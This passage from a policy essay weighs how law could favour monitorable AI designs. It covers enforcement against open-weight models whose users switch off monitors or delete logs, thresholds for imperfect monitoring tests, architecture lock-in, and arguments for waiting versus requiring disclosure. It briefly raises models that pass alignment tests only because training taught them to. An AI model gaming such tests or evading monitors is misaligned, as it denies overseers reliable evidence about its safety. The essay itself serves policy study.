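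With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, outsiders can measure the depth and test the chain of thought themselves. But enforcement is harder after release, because a user can retrain the model, switch off the monitor, delete the logs or, with some looped models, run the layers more times. Making the original developer liable for everything later users do might stop companies from releasing open models at all, and a rule that each user keep records would be almost impossible to enforce against individuals.

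### Wrong thresholds

Imperfect tests weaken a penalty in a predictable way. The incentive to choose a legible design is the expected penalty for failing, multiplied by the difference between the two designs' chances of failing:

incentive = expected penalty × (chance that the opaque design fails − chance that the legible design fails)

In the earlier example, a fine with an expected cost of $270 million outweighed a $200 million gain from opacity. If the regulator relies on a test that fails 70% of opaque designs and 10% of legible ones, the incentive falls to $270 million × (0.7 − 0.1), or $162 million, and the developer keeps the opaque design. Raising the pass mark may not help, because more legible designs would also fail.

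A threshold can also become outdated. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour might be adequate for an agent that edits spreadsheets but not for one that can break into other companies' networks. A regulator could adjust the threshold more easily than a legislature could amend a statute, and could set different thresholds for different uses.

### Locking in the wrong design

Until interpretability methods offer similar insight, the Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need a chain of thought. If researchers learned to read activations well, an opaque architecture with a good interpreter could be easier to oversee than a Transformer whose chain of thought leaves things out. A ban on opaque architectures might then keep the Transformer in use even though it was harder to oversee, and companies that had built products around it would have a reason to defend the ban.

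A legislature could write the Forum's condition into the law. Any ban or depth limit could expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it. A developer could also get an exemption by using activations to pass the same monitoring tests that other developers pass with text. Shah and Dragan's approach includes this kind of exemption.

Delaney worries that ending a restriction could cause a very dangerous jump in capability. If developers keep to readable reasoning for a while and then abandon it together, they could suddenly apply enormous computing power to the newly permitted designs. Phasing out the restriction would reduce that risk, for instance by raising a depth limit gradually and testing models at each step.

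### The case for waiting

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that the science needed for strict enforcement doesn't exist yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit AI companies before there are enough claims to check. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on them. A court or regulator that attached large penalties to monitorability scores would face the same problem, and would give developers another reason to train for the tests.

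Waiting also seems less risky if the worst designs are still hypothetical. Davies and Bearman note that nobody has confirmed that a frontier model uses latent reasoning, so lawmakers writing a rule now would have to guess what such a model would look like. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak advises starting with measurement, which also supports waiting.

But if a legislature waits for perfect tests, the designs it wanted to discourage may already be everywhere and, as Mallen warned, hugely expensive to replace. AISI's estimate of the time horizon for maths without written reasoning grew more than eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which came out about two months later.

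The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger against bans and large fines than against disclosure. Cotra herself wants more evidence made public, because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on companies' private judgement. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend three steps they think are worth taking whatever the size of the tax: developers should publish monitorability results, governments should prepare to verify them, and outside researchers should work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures in case chains of thought disappear anyway. A legislature could require disclosure now and authorize a regulator to add penalties once independent laboratories testing the same model reach similar results.
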